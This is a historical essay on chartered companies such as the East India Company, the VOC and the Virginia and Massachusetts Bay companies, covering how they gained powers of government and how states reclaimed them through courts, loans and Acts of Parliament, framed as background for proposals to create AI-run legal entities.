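# Chartered companies with sovereign powers and what their history implies for AI-run entities

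## What chartered companies were and which powers of government they held

A chartered company was a trading corporation that a ruler or legislature created by a written charter listing its rights, powers and duties. Most had a monopoly on trade with a distant region. Several also governed there, raising troops, taxing and judging people, coining money and making treaties. European states founded these governing companies from about 1600 to the 1880s and eventually took back the governing powers of all of them, in several ways and often very late.

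Artificial intelligence has revived interest in this history in two forms. The first concerns today's large technology firms, including AI companies, which are run by people. DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, a reprint of an August 2026 essay by the historian William Dalrymple, compares these firms with the English East India Company, whose private army had some 200,000 men in 1803, about twice as many as the standing British Army. The second concerns AI-run entities, meaning organisations whose main decisions an AI system would make. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal to give an AI agent its own legal entity, which could sign contracts, own property and be sued, in a trial scheme under official supervision. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that legal personhood for frontier AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, and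 part of the paper discusses "machine corporations".

Nobody proposes to give an AI-run entity an army, but chartered companies have held armies and territory, and states recovered both. Whether states could do the same with an organisation that has no people in charge depends on how they did it with the companies.

### Corporation, monopoly and joint stock

A corporation is a body that the law treats as a person distinct from its members, so it can hold property, sue, and survive when members die or leave. Towns and merchant guilds had claimed that status since the Middle Ages. Elizabeth I gave it to a group of London merchants on 31 December 1600 through the *Charter of the East India Company*, which made them "one body corporate and politick". According to Ilbert's *The Government of India* (1922), the company's first members were the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and burgesses.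 Each year the members elected a governor and 24 managers, the forerunners of the company's directors.

The Company's chief privilege was its monopoly. For fifteen years no other English subject could trade by sea between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, in effect across the Indian and Pacific Oceans, without the Company's licence. An unlicensed trader, or interloper, risked prison and the loss of ship and cargo. Ilbert thought this reasonable for its time. He argued that no international law protected merchants outside a small part of the world, that competition between nations meant fighting, and that only a strong association could bargain with Asian rulers, discipline its own staff and drive off European rivals. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, add that investors wanted a reward for the risk, and a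 monopoly was the cheapest one for the ruler to offer.

At first the Company had no common capital. Each subscriber paid towards a particular voyage and took a share of its earnings. After 1612 the members pooled their money in a joint stock, a common fund in which each held a share. Several such funds existed side by side for decades, until a charter from Oliver Cromwell merged them in 1657. The Dutch East India Company (VOC) had joint-stock ownership from its foundation in 1602. Permanent capital mattered for government as well as trade. Phillips and Sharman argue that a company that could absorb a failed expedition could also plan over many years and build lasting alliances with local rulers.

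Historians now call a chartered company that held powers of government a company-state. A review in Connections, a journal of global history, credits the term to Philip Stern. In *The Company-State* (2011), Stern treats the East India Company as already a political body and a sovereign well before its conquests in Bengal in the 1750s. Phillips and Sharman use the term for a whole class of hybrid organisations that waged war, conducted diplomacy, collected taxes and dispensed criminal justice, while merchants and investors owned them and expected a profit.

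### The East India Company's powers, grant by grant

Elizabeth's charter granted very few powers of government. The members could make "reasonable" laws for their own employees and sailors, enforced by fines and imprisonment, as long as these did not contradict English law. Ilbert points out that ordinary towns and trading corporations made by-laws on much the same terms.

Accounts disagree about whether the East India Company's original charter let it wage war. According to DT Next's reprint, the charter authorised the Company to wage war and run colonies from the start. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, a study of the Company's own records, holds that it could fight from 1600, but with the Crown's ships. Ilbert's detailed digest of the charter lists no power to wage war or run colonies, and the commentary published with the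 *Charter of the East India Company* notes that the VOC, unlike its English rival, had explicit powers of war and diplomacy. The digest is probably the safest guide to what the Queen granted, but not to what the Company's captains did, since they used violence from the first voyage in 1601.

The Company began with roughly the capacities that the Delaware proposal would give an AI agent, plus a monopoly and some power to discipline its staff. It gained its other powers gradually, and James I granted those over crime. Its commanders had been sailing with royal commissions to apply martial law, because the Company's own penalties were too weak for a long voyage. In 1615 the King let the Company issue these commissions itself, and in 1623 he extended the arrangement to its officers on land, with a jury for capital cases.

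Charles II granted the Company much broader powers in his charter of 1661, which allowed it to send warships, men and ammunition to its trading posts, build forts, appoint commanders, and make "peace or war" with any non-Christian people in the places where it traded. The governor and council of each post could now try civil and criminal cases under English law. *Selected Documents on Eighteenth Century Anglo-Indian Legal History* highlights the clause that extended their jurisdiction beyond the Company's employees to everyone living under it, whatever their origin.

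In 1669 Charles handed the Company Bombay, which he had acquired by marrying the Portuguese princess Catherine of Braganza, for a rent of £10 a year. The grant conveyed "absolute Dominion, and Sovereignty" over the port and island, and Srivastava says this was the first time the Company's charters mentioned sovereignty. A charter of 1677 added the right to mint coins at Bombay, valid in the East Indies but not in England.

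By the end of the 1680s the Company had most of the legal powers of a state. From 1683 it could raise and train its own land forces and impose martial law against invasion or rebellion, and from 1686 it could appoint admirals. In 1687 James II let it charter a municipal corporation at Madras, although creating corporations was a prerogative of the Crown. Ministers discussed in cabinet whose seal the charter should bear and chose the Company's.

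The Crown kept some control over the Company. It could end the charter of 1600 on two years' warning if the trade proved unprofitable to the realm. The charter of 1609 had no fixed term, but the Crown could end it on three years' notice, given proof of injury to the nation. In 1683 Charles II reserved the Crown's sovereign right over the Company's forts and the Crown's power to intervene in questions of war and peace. Srivastava endorses the view that neither Crown nor Parliament could simply revoke the Company's sovereign powers. The notice clauses fit that view badly, although the 1609 clause required proof of injury and so did not let the Crown end the charter at will.

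Sources differ on how much governing the Company did with these powers. Ilbert places everything before 1765 in a "trading period", and some evidence supports him. The council at Madras made little use of its criminal jurisdiction until 1678, when it resolved to sit as a court in the fort's chapel on Wednesdays and Saturdays. Linda Colley's 2020 essay in the London Review of Books reports Phillips and Sharman's finding that the Company rarely had more than a thousand troops in India before 1750. But Peers (2012), in a review of Stern's book, describes a company that by the late 1680s was at war with both Siam and the Nawab of Bengal, had recently put down a rebellion at Bombay, and decided who could carry an umbrella in Madras. Stern seems right about the powers the Company held, and Ilbert about the small scale on which it used them. The Crown had granted nearly all of these powers some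 seventy years before the conquest of Bengal gave the Company the revenue to use them on a large scale, and they looked fairly harmless in the meantime.

### Why rulers delegated

Seventeenth-century rulers used chartered companies mainly because merchants could supply the money. They had trouble governing their own countries, let alone ports in Asia, and England had no permanent public debt to borrow through until 1694. The London merchants had subscribed £30,133 by September 1599, before they had a charter. Companies still appealed to governments for this reason in the nineteenth century. In 1868 Otto von Bismarck, quoted in the review in Connections, called the supposed benefits of colonies mostly illusory because the expense so often exceeded the gain. When he later took up colonies, he used chartered companies to administer them.

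Rulers had to give companies real autonomy to attract private capital, and those who wanted the money without giving up control did badly. Phillips and Sharman describe how French kings promised investors a say in management and security for their capital, then broke every promise, until shares in the French companies were so unattractive that nobles could buy them instead of paying a fine. Portugal ran its Asian empire directly through royal officials on three-year postings. Many of them diverted the revenue to themselves, and the VOC took Malacca and Ceylon from the Portuguese.

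Distance was the other practical reason. A voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months each way, so a question and its answer took ten. As Srivastava observes, a major war could begin and end in that time. No king could direct operations with that delay, and company managers could barely do so. The London managers of the Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in northern Canada, told their agents that, "being soe farr absent", they had to leave affairs to the agents' discretion. The delay made delegation sensible, but it also meant that anyone in London who wanted to restrain a company would learn of its actions months later.

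Deniability is often given as a further motive, but the evidence is mixed. Phillips and Sharman make the related point that because a company did not directly represent its king, its agents could pose as supplicants at one Asian court and overlords at another without embarrassing him. The Company encouraged this separation for its own purposes, telling its agents to take Mughal grants in its name rather than the English nation's. But Elizabeth made the merchants wait fifteen months for their charter because she was negotiating peace with Spain and did not want to give offence. She evidently expected the Spanish to hold her responsible for what she chartered.

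### Layered sovereignty

Early modern Europeans generally took it for granted that several bodies could hold powers of government at once, with no clear superior among them. Historians call this layered sovereignty. Great landowners, city governments and the Church all exercised their own authority alongside the monarch's. In a passage that Peers picks out, Stern likens the Company's governors to lords of the manor, who administered justice and exacted fines within their estates. Overseas, rulers delegated authority to ship captains, garrison commanders and town councils as well as to companies. Few people in 1661 would therefore have said, as a modern reader would, that a king who let merchants make war had given away part of the state. The Crown did give something up at Bombay, where it had its own officers and soldiers, and the grant of 1669 let the Company take any who were willing into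 its service. Elsewhere in Asia, the Company set up its own trading posts and forts, which gave the King a presence he could not otherwise have afforded.

A rival theory held that sovereignty could not be divided. Jean Bodin argued in 1576 that a ruler who shares the marks of sovereignty with subjects is no longer sovereign, and Thomas Hobbes also held that sovereignty was indivisible in the following century. Srivastava answers that both men were proposing a remedy for the disorder around them, not describing how European states worked.

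The question also came before a court in 1683, when the Company sued an interloper named Thomas Sandys. His lawyers argued that the Company's powers had altered the constitution of England and made it "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The Company won, but only because the court held that the King alone controlled trade, war and peace, and that the Company's authority was therefore his. The court also observed that long possession of the trade would in time give a right to it. Ninety years later, the directors defended their powers against Parliament as rights of their own.

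By then the older view of sovereignty as layered was in decline. Srivastava dates the change to the late eighteenth century, when the Company's claims began to alarm the politicians who had tolerated them. Raianu (2025), summarising Stern, dates it to the early nineteenth, when a centralising state took charge of the empire. Phillips and Sharman stress that states had also become strong enough to rule overseas directly.

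### The companies and the questions

The main evidence comes from seven companies. The VOC and the East India Company were exceptionally large, but some of the others never were. Colley, reviewing Phillips and Sharman's *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), fairly complains that the book makes much of organisations that, on its own evidence, were often puny and short-lived. The smaller companies still matter here because a state had to find a way to end their powers too.

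| Company | Chartered | Region | Powers of government | How the powers ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 1600 | Asia, chiefly India | Armed forces, war and peace, courts, coinage; later taxation | Acts of Parliament, 1773–1858 |
| Dutch East India Company (VOC) | 1602 | Indian Ocean and Southeast Asia | War, treaties, forts, courts | Insolvency and state takeover, 1790s |
| Virginia Company | 1606 | Eastern North America | Settlement, local laws, appointment of governors | Court judgment, 1624 |
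| Massachusetts Bay Company | 1628–29 | New England | Elected government, local laws | Court judgment, 1684 |
| Hudson's Bay Company | 1670 | Northern and western Canada | Armed forces, forts, civil and criminal justice | Surrender for payment, 1870 |
| Royal Niger Company | 1886 | Lower Niger | Treaties, customs duties, courts, armed constabulary | Buyout, 1900 |
| British South Africa Company | 1889 | Present-day Zimbabwe and Zambia | Police, courts, taxes, land grants | Handover, 1923–24 |

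Company rule ended in too many different ways for a single account, so each case is examined using the same five questions. The first is what leverage the state had, such as a notice clause, a debt or command of the sea route. The second is what prompted the state to act when it did, since complaints had usually been piling up for years. The third is which instrument it used, and the fourth is what it took on as a result, whether compensation, the company's debts or a war. The fifth is what the company kept. The Hudson's Bay Company, for example, kept selling furs after it stopped governing in 1870.

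## Virginia, London and Massachusetts Bay: charters cancelled in court, 1624–1684

The oldest way for an English king to take powers back from a chartered body was to sue it. Since the thirteenth century the Crown had used the action of quo warranto ("by what authority") against lords and towns that held their own courts or charged their own tolls. The Stuart kings used it against whole corporations. A corporation that could not show a valid royal grant, or had misused one, could lose its charter without an Act of Parliament. Of the seven companies, Virginia and Massachusetts Bay lost their charters in court. The City of London, a municipal corporation rather than a trading company, lost its charter between the two, and the reaction did much to discredit the remedy.

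### Quo warranto step by step: the Virginia Company

*The Records of the Virginia Company of London* (Kingsbury, 1936) devotes a hundred pages to the record of the case against the company, in Latin and in translation. The attorney general, Sir Thomas Coventry, began the case on 4 November 1623 by filing an information, a formal complaint on the King's behalf, in the court of King's Bench. He accused thirty named members, and all the rest, of having used many powers for at least three years "without any warrant". The first was the power to be a corporation, and others included owning land, governing everyone in Virginia, taxing traders and applying martial law. The court ordered the sheriff to bring the members in to answer.

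The burden of proof then lay on the company, whose members had to produce a grant for each power or give it up. Twenty-four of the thirty appeared through an attorney in late November. They relied on royal charters of 1609 and 1612 and claimed only what these allowed, such as a 5 per cent duty on the goods of English traders from outside the company and 10 per cent on foreigners' goods. They disclaimed other powers on the list, including imprisoning people for breaking company by-laws, and said they had never used martial law.

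In January 1624 Coventry responded to this plea with a demurrer, which leaves the facts undisputed but asks the judges to rule that they are no defence in law. The company objected that he had neither answered its charters nor denied them. The judges put off their decision twice, then found for the King on 24 May. They convicted the members of usurping the powers, seized those powers into the King's hands, barred the members from ever using them again, and ordered the arrest of the 24 to answer for a fine.

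The judges did not explain why two royal charters were not enough authority for the company's powers, or mention the colony's deaths and the company's debts, which were the reasons the King had sued. According to Wesley Frank Craven's history *The Virginia Company Of London, 1606-1624*, available from Project Gutenberg, the company had run out of money by 1621 and was splitting into hostile factions. Before suing, James I had tried a milder remedy. In 1620 he told the members not to re-elect their treasurer, Sir Edwin Sandys, so they elected an ally who presided on Sandys's behalf. In March 1622 an Indian attack killed more than 350 colonists, and another 500 died by the end of the year, partly because the company could not send enough help. A census early in 1625 counted 1,275 people in the colony.

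The Crown controlled the company well before a court ruled against it. In May 1623 it appointed a commission of inquiry, which impounded the company's records and took over its correspondence with Virginia. Craven thinks this effectively ended the company's rule. That autumn the Privy Council, the King's executive council, offered a new charter protecting individual investors' rights but putting the colony's government under closer royal supervision. The Crown sued only after the members refused, at a meeting that most of Sandys's opponents did not attend. It kept to some of the forms of a fair trial. A calendar of state papers on British History Online records an order of 21 November 1623 to return the company's books, now that a quo warranto had called its charters into question.

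The handover in Virginia was undramatic. In August 1624 James issued a commission keeping Sir Francis Wyatt, whom the company had sent out in 1621, as governor. In it, as printed in the National Park Service's *James Towne*, the King complained that the company "did not submit their charters to be reformed". Virginia remained a royal colony until 1776. The company that ran Bermuda had many of the same investors and quarrels and went through the same inquiry, but it survived for another sixty years. Its leading members could pay its debts, and nobody in Bermuda was starving.

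### Forfeiture for misuse: the City of London

The Virginia judges rejected the company's warrant, but a corporation with a valid charter could also lose it through misuse. The theory was that the King granted powers on trust, for the good government of his subjects, and that a holder who broke the trust forfeited the grant. Lawyers had long accepted this for a single privilege, such as the right to hold a market. It was much less clear that a corporation could forfeit its existence, and Charles II's suit against the City of London depended on that point.

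His attorney general, Sir Robert Sawyer, filed the information in 1681. *The City of London's Plea to the Quo Warranto*, printed the next year, argued that no officer's misconduct could forfeit liberties that Parliament had repeatedly confirmed. The precedents for seizing the charter were not very encouraging for the King. *The Forfeitures of London's Charter*, another pamphlet of 1682, recounted the seizures since Henry III's reign and how the City had recovered its charter afterwards.

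The judges ruled for the King in June 1683. Their decision, printed in *Atrocious Judges*, a collection of judicial lives, states that a corporation like London could be forfeited for "breach of the trust" placed in it. They found that the City had breached this trust by assuming a power to raise money through its by-laws and by making a petition that they considered scandalous to the King. *The Case of the Charter of London Stated*, a 1683 pamphlet, shows that the money in dispute included charges on people who came to the City's markets.

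These were weak grounds for ending a corporation that governed the capital. If the market charges were illegal, a court could have struck them down without dissolving the corporation. The diarist John Evelyn was present when the mayor, sheriffs and aldermen knelt before the King to submit. In his entry *18th June 1683*, he wrote that the Lord Keeper, the King's chief law officer, lectured them about riotous behaviour at the recent election of sheriffs, when citizens kept voting for two candidates after the meeting had formally closed. London's sheriffs chose juries, including those that tried the King's opponents, so the election probably mattered more to the King than the market charges did.

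After the judgment the Crown could choose who held office. It also chose officeholders in other towns, many of which accepted new charters on the King's terms. *The King against John Monk*, a later lawsuit about Chester, recites a charter of February 1685 in which Charles appointed the city's first 24 aldermen.

Property was harder to deal with, because under the traditional rule land given to a corporation went back to the donor when the corporation ended. Lane quotes William Blackstone on this rule in *Webb v. Moler*, an Ohio judgment of 1838. Applied strictly in London, the rule would have put every lease of City land in doubt, but people acting as trustees under royal authority kept letting the land and collecting the rents.

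### Scire facias and the problem of distance: Massachusetts Bay

The King's sheriffs could reach the members of the Virginia Company and the citizens of London, but not the leaders of the Massachusetts Bay Company, who had moved to New England in 1630 and taken the charter with them.

The Crown first sued the Massachusetts Bay Company in 1635. *Why the Constitution Was Written Down*, a 2019 law review article by Bowie, begins its account with Sir Ferdinando Gorges and Captain John Mason, who had rival plans for the region. The Crown won judgment against members who were still in England and ordered the colony to send back the charter. The colony did not send it, and within a few years Charles I was fighting a civil war. The suit had a lasting effect because the colony's leaders feared that any breach of the charter would give the King another case. Bowie argues that they therefore learned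 to justify their decisions from its exact words.

Edward Randolph, an English official who had spent years collecting evidence against the colony, prompted the second attempt. In June 1683, the same month as the London judgment, he accused the colony of coining money, setting up its own admiralty court and penalising members of the Church of England who stayed away from Puritan services (*Edward Randolph condemns the Massachussetts Bay Company*). The ministers who considered these charges also found that the colony's agents in London had no authority to agree to changes in its government. They recommended a quo warranto.

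The writ set a date by which the defendant had to appear, but an English sheriff had no authority to deliver it in Boston. Randolph took the papers across himself and arrived after the date had passed. The Crown's lawyers abandoned the suit and brought a different one.

Scire facias ("make known") was a writ from the Court of Chancery, which kept the official copies of royal grants. The Crown used it to challenge a grant itself, rather than someone's use of a power, as in quo warranto. Under the writ, a sheriff notified the holder, who then had to show why the court should not cancel the grant. It was an ordinary tool for undoing defective grants, and the Crown did not always win. In *Rex & Regina v Kempe*, decided in 1695, the Crown failed to cancel a man's appointment as a customs searcher at Plymouth, a post that Charles II had earlier granted to others.

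Chancery also had looser rules on notice. If a sheriff reported twice that he could find nobody to notify, the court treated the defendant as notified. The summons of 1684 gave the company about a month to appear, less time than a single Atlantic crossing usually took. No adequate answer arrived in time. According to Archontology, a reference site on historical offices, the court declared the charter "vacated, cancelled and annihilated" on 13 October 1684 (23 October in the modern calendar).

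In October 1685 James II, who had succeeded his brother Charles that year, commissioned Joseph Dudley, a former agent of the colony, to lead a temporary government. The commission's text, in the Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *Joseph Dudley's Commission as President of the Council for New England*, describes the colony's government as "now in our hands". But the old government carried on in Boston until 25 May 1686, more than nineteen months after it lost its charter.

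Distance made it harder for the Crown to enforce a judgment against a charter, but the colonists' willingness to obey probably mattered more. In Massachusetts, the judgment of the 1630s achieved almost nothing, and the judgment of 1684 took effect only when a new government took office in Boston. Virginia was about as far from London, yet the King took control of it without sending an army. He had the company's members and its letters in London, a governor in Virginia who was willing to change masters, and colonists who badly needed supplies. Massachusetts fed itself and elected its own leaders, so it had much less reason to comply. The Crown needed local help there too, and found some because the colony was divided. The Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *Historical Introduction* describes how, when some of the colony's leaders wavered in the 1680s, defenders of the charter voted their own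 spokesmen into a majority.

### The reaction of 1688–1691

James II lost these gains along with his throne. In October 1688, with William of Orange about to invade, he restored the old charters of London and many other towns in the hope of winning support. In April 1689, about a thousand armed men entered Boston, overthrew the royal governor and demanded the return of the colony's charter.

In May 1690 Parliament cancelled the 1683 judgment against London through the *London, Quo Warranto Judgment Reversed Act 1689*, which called it "illegall and arbitrary". The Act also barred anyone from ever again seizing the City's corporation for any forfeiture or misdeed. Most of its clauses deal with the seven years in between, when people with doubtful authority had judged lawsuits, admitted citizens and leased land. Undoing the judgment completely would have harmed too many people who had relied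 on it, so Parliament left the court decisions standing and confirmed leases made for fair value at the old rents. It restored the officers of 1683 to their posts, unless they had resigned or been removed for good cause.

Massachusetts did less well than the City of London. William and Mary granted it a new charter in place of the old one (printed in the Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *Charter of the Province of the Massachusetts Bay 1691*). The new charter let the Crown choose the governor, so the company permanently lost its old independence. The City had more influence at Westminster than a distant colony did, but the legal case against Massachusetts had also been stronger. One of the colony's own agents had admitted that coining money was a serious crime.

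The Act protected London alone. Parliament did not say which part of the judges' reasoning was wrong, and it kept the general rule that a corporation could forfeit its charter for misuse. The main change was in how people used the action. Capper, McCormick and Dawson (2025), in *Quo Warranto and the Borough Office Holder, 1700–1792*, find hundreds of eighteenth-century cases against individual mayors, aldermen and burgesses, brought to strike them off the parliamentary voting lists. These cases were still political, but they removed officers one at a time and left the corporation in place.

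None of the five other companies lost its powers in court. The memory of 1683 is a likely reason, at least for the British ones, although later governments also needed the courts less because they could pass an Act of Parliament instead. Court actions to revoke company charters remained in use longer in the United States. In 1838 Lane still treated it as settled law that a corporation's privileges ended only after a judgment on scire facias or quo warranto, and later in the century American states brought quo warranto suits against the large industrial trusts.

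## The East India Company becomes a government and a force in Parliament, 1757–1783

After the East India Company conquered Bengal, ministers did not try to cancel its charter in court, as the Stuarts might have done. The Company was one of the state's main creditors, some of its directors sat in the House of Commons, and it held its richest territory by a grant from the Mughal emperor, not from the King. From 1767 Parliament tried taking a share of the Company's revenue, then regulating it in return for a loan. In 1783 ministers tried to replace its management, and the attempt brought down the government.

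### From trade to taxation

The Company first raised Indian troops to fight the French, who had captured Madras in 1746 and were already recruiting Indian infantry, or sepoys. Bengal was by then the source of most of the Company's trade. It belonged in theory to the Mughal Empire, but a largely independent governor, the nawab, ruled it. In 1756 the nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, took the Company's settlement at Calcutta. A force under Robert Clive recovered the town in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June. According to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019), Clive then took £2.5 million from the Bengal treasury for the Company and £160,000 for himself.

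The Crown made such wars more attractive. A charter of 1758, which Ilbert summarises, let the Company keep any plunder that its own forces took in wars to redress or prevent an injury, a condition that was easy to meet. The Company could also sign treaties giving up land conquered from Indian rulers without asking the King.

After another victory, at Buxar in 1764, Clive obtained the diwani from the emperor Shah Alam, which gave the Company the right to collect the revenue and administer civil justice in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Clive had argued that the Company must "become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name". He left a nawab in office, who lived on the Company's payments and was responsible for criminal justice and law and order. Indian officials went on collecting the taxes until 1772, but the Company received the money and maintained the army.

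The Company's army in India seldom exceeded a thousand men before 1750 but had grown to some 30,000 by about 1770, according to Ilbert. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that it had 50,000 men. He also claimed that the Company had 20 million subjects, about twice the modern estimate that Srivastava uses.

The Company's employees profited more from Bengal than the Company did. Early in the century a clerk with five years' service earned £10 a year and a member of a governing council £80, so employees had always lived by trading on their own account. After Plassey they could also extort money, and a Commons committee found in 1773 that princes and others in Bengal had handed over nearly £6 million between 1757 and 1766, not counting the grant to Clive. Clive tried to replace the bribes with official shares in the profits of a salt monopoly, which he thought would bring a colonel at least £7,000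 a year.

Famine struck Bengal in 1769–1770. Ilbert writes that it killed more than a third of the inhabitants, and that the directors went on declaring dividends of 12 and 12½ per cent. In 1771 they decided that the Company would collect the revenue itself instead of leaving this to Indian officials. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal the next year, moved the treasury to Calcutta and put a British collector in each district, with a civil and a criminal court. The courts' authority still came in theory from the Mughal government, but the Company was now openly governing Bengal, seven years after it had begun to receive the province's taxes.

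### From the King's grant to the Company's own right

The Company's view of its own powers changed too, according to Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. Srivastava searched the records of all 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795 for meetings with the Company's sovereignty on the agenda. Few people at the time used the word "sovereignty", so she also included items in which the directors claimed governing "rights". Her published yearly count covers directors' meetings from 1750 to 1775. It rises around peace settlements with the French and the Dutch and again after the grant of the diwani, and peaks in 1773, when Parliament was debating how to regulate the Company.

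Srivastava concludes that the Company first claimed its powers as a privilege delegated by the Crown and later as a right of its own. *East India Company v. Sandys* shows the earlier position. The Admiralty had stopped the ship of Sandys, an interloper, on the Thames at the Company's request. Sandys did not deny that he was bound for the East, but argued that the monopoly was void at common law. The Company's lawyers pointed out that the Company, not the Crown, maintained the forts and diplomacy that made the trade possible, but they were still defending a royal grant. The Company won because its authority was the King's.

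When a rival company threatened the monopoly in 1698, the directors petitioned Parliament to protect their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In the petitions of 1772–73 they wrote only of rights, which they called "sacred", and described the appointment of officials in India as "their undoubted legal right". Srivastava attributes the change to war, which led to negotiations with Indian rulers and European rivals that forced the Company to say what it owned and on whose authority. After telling the Dutch and the French that it was a ruler in Bengal, the Company could less easily present itself to Parliament as only a licensee.

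The change in language is well documented, but it may not mean quite what Srivastava thinks. In the same petitions the directors appealed to "the Law of the Land", as any English corporation defending its property would have done. They had also made bolder claims before the conquest. In the 1680s they held that the authority of Crown and Parliament stopped at the borders of England and Wales and the town of Berwick, and in 1689 they wrote that revenue "must make us a nation in India". The conquest probably did less to create the idea than to give the Company something worth claiming. Ministers faced the same practical difficulty on either reading. A government can withdraw a privilege it has granted, but if the Company's powers were its property, Parliament would have to buy them or be seen to confiscate them.

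### Influence in Parliament and votes for sale

The Company had been buying political support for decades. In 1693 it failed, apparently by oversight, to pay a new tax on joint-stock companies and so forfeited its charter. Its governor, Sir Josiah Child, got a new one that October with what Ilbert calls "profuse bribes". The Commons did not investigate until the spring of 1695. According to Bogart's *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (2017), the Company was then alleged to have spent more than £200,000 to influence the King and members of Parliament. That was about a twentieth of the state's tax revenue for the year.

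Despite the bribes, Parliament gave the trade in 1698 to a rival group that offered the state a loan of £2 million, several times the Company's own offer. The two companies merged in 1709, and the merged company relied more on lending. It lent the government £1.2 million without interest at the merger and another £1 million at 3 per cent in 1744, and got a longer monopoly each time. These loans gave the Company leverage over the government, which could not end the monopoly without first repaying them.

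The Company was also represented in the Commons, where Bogart finds that between four and nine current or former directors sat at any one time from 1722 to 1747. For later years he uses an earlier historian's counts of all the MPs who represented the Company's interests, based on parliamentary lists and Company records. There were 57 in May 1784, a tenth of the House, and 101 at the peak in April 1805, or 15 per cent of a House enlarged by the union with Ireland. Estimates that include every MP who owned Company stock are much higher, up to about 40 per cent. The counts Bogart uses are a better guide to influence, because a member with a small holding might never vote with the Company in mind. Even the 57 did not vote as a bloc, since about 63 per cent supported the government of the day and a quarter opposed it.

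Rich shareholders could also buy control of the Company itself. The Court of Proprietors, the general meeting of voting shareholders, elected all 24 directors every year. Anyone with £500 of stock had one vote, and a larger holding gave no more. A rich shareholder could therefore gain votes by "splitting", which meant transferring stock in £500 lots to friends who voted as he wished and then handed it back. *The 'Little Parliament'* (Bowen, 1991) reports only 2,826 stock accounts in March 1773, so a few hundred borrowed votes could matter a great deal. In 1767 Parliament required voters to have held their stock for six months, so splitters began making the transfers six months before the election.

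Employees who came home rich, known as nabobs, had the strongest reason to buy votes, since the directors could prosecute them for how they had made their money. According to the Journal of the American Revolution, two to three hundred officials returned between the 1760s and the 1780s, and several of them became MPs. *Investment and Empire in the Later Eighteenth Century* (Bowen, 1989) traces how events in Bengal in the 1760s changed who owned the stock.

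The politician Edmund Burke, who bought East India Company stock in 1780, sat on a Commons committee that examined the results. Its report of June 1783, reprinted in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. 08 (of 12)*, argues that a Company shareholder "will always be, in the first instance, a politician". A bank's shareholders want the bank to do well, but a share in the Company also brought a say in the government of an empire and in thousands of lucrative appointments. People would pay for that influence even if the Company lost money.

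### The £400,000 a year and the crash of 1772

When the proprietors heard about the diwani, they demanded a share of it. The directors objected that the Company was in debt, but the proprietors raised the dividend from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766 and to 12½ per cent in 1767. The new wealth also attracted the government, and in November 1766 the Commons set up an inquiry.

Lord Chatham, who led the ministry, held that the conquests belonged to the Crown. This was hard to establish because the Mughal emperor, not the Crown, had granted the diwani. If challenged by a quo warranto to show its authority, the Company could have produced the emperor's grant. Ilbert describes how it later appealed to Mughal or British authority, whichever suited it. Most MPs were also badly prepared for the subject. Bowen (2009) notes in *The policy-makers* that India had hardly figured in parliamentary politics before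 the 1760s.

Parliament did not settle who owned the Company's territories and took money instead. Acts passed in 1767 required the Company to pay the state £400,000 a year for two years and let it keep the territories and their revenue for the same period. Another Act overrode the proprietors and limited the dividend to 10 per cent for the time being. In 1769 Parliament extended the payments for five years and let the dividend rise by no more than one point a year, to a maximum of 12½ per cent. If the dividend fell below 10 per cent, the payment to the state would fall too. The government therefore shared in the profits of conquest and had a reason to want high dividends, but it still had no say in how the Company ruled Bengal.

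The profits were much smaller than everyone had assumed. By about 1770 the Company's debts had passed £6 million. On top of the cost of its army, it was paying about £1 million a year to the emperor, the Nawab and other Indian rulers. A war with Haidar Ali of Mysore had ended in 1769 on his terms, and Dutch smugglers were taking the Company's tea sales in America. Bogart blames the crisis mainly on the cost of war and partly on the payments to the state. In 1771–72 a group of directors also speculated improperly in the Company's own stock, and the scandal ruined the chairman, Sir George Colebrooke.

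In July 1772 the directors admitted that the Company would be £1,293,000 short over the next three months. In August the chairman and his deputy told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save it. The Company was now the more dependent side in its relationship with the government, for the first time since the conquest.

### The Regulating Act of 1773

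North took the opportunity to tell Parliament that the directors were incapable of governing the territories and that the Crown would do it better, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. In May 1773 the Commons resolved that all conquests rightfully belonged to the state. The directors replied that they would rather go without the loan than accept the terms, and warned that the bill would "annihilate at once the powers of the East India Company". North did not press the state's claim to ownership. He also left the Company's trading monopoly in place, because it was the main means of bringing Bengal's revenue to Britain.

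One Act lent the Company £1.4 million (£1.5 million according to Srivastava) at 4 per cent and suspended the annual £400,000 payment until the Company had repaid the loan. The Act capped dividends at 6 per cent until then, and afterwards at 7 per cent until the Company had cut its bond debt to £1.5 million. The Company also had to send its accounts to the Treasury every six months.

The other Act, usually called the Regulating Act, changed how the Company governed itself and Bengal. It raised the shareholding needed to vote to £1,000 of stock, held for a year, and gave large shareholders up to four votes. Directors would serve four years instead of one, so that they depended less on the next election. They had to send ministers copies of everything about revenue, war or government within fourteen days of receiving letters from India. A governor-general and a council of four would rule Bengal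 and have some control over Madras and Bombay. The Act appointed the first five men, headed by Hastings, for five years. Only the King could remove them during that term, and only if the directors asked him to. The Crown would appoint the judges of a new supreme court at Calcutta. Senior officials received very large salaries, including £25,000 a year for the governor-general, and could no longer trade privately or accept presents.

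The financial terms worked. The Company had repaid the loan by 1778 and later cut its bond debt as required.

Much of the rest failed, for reasons given in the committee report that Burke reprints. The new voting rules were supposed to give control of the Company to people with a serious stake in it. But the returned employees could easily afford the required £1,000, and extra votes for large holdings increased their influence. The ballot remained secret, so nobody could hold them responsible for their votes.

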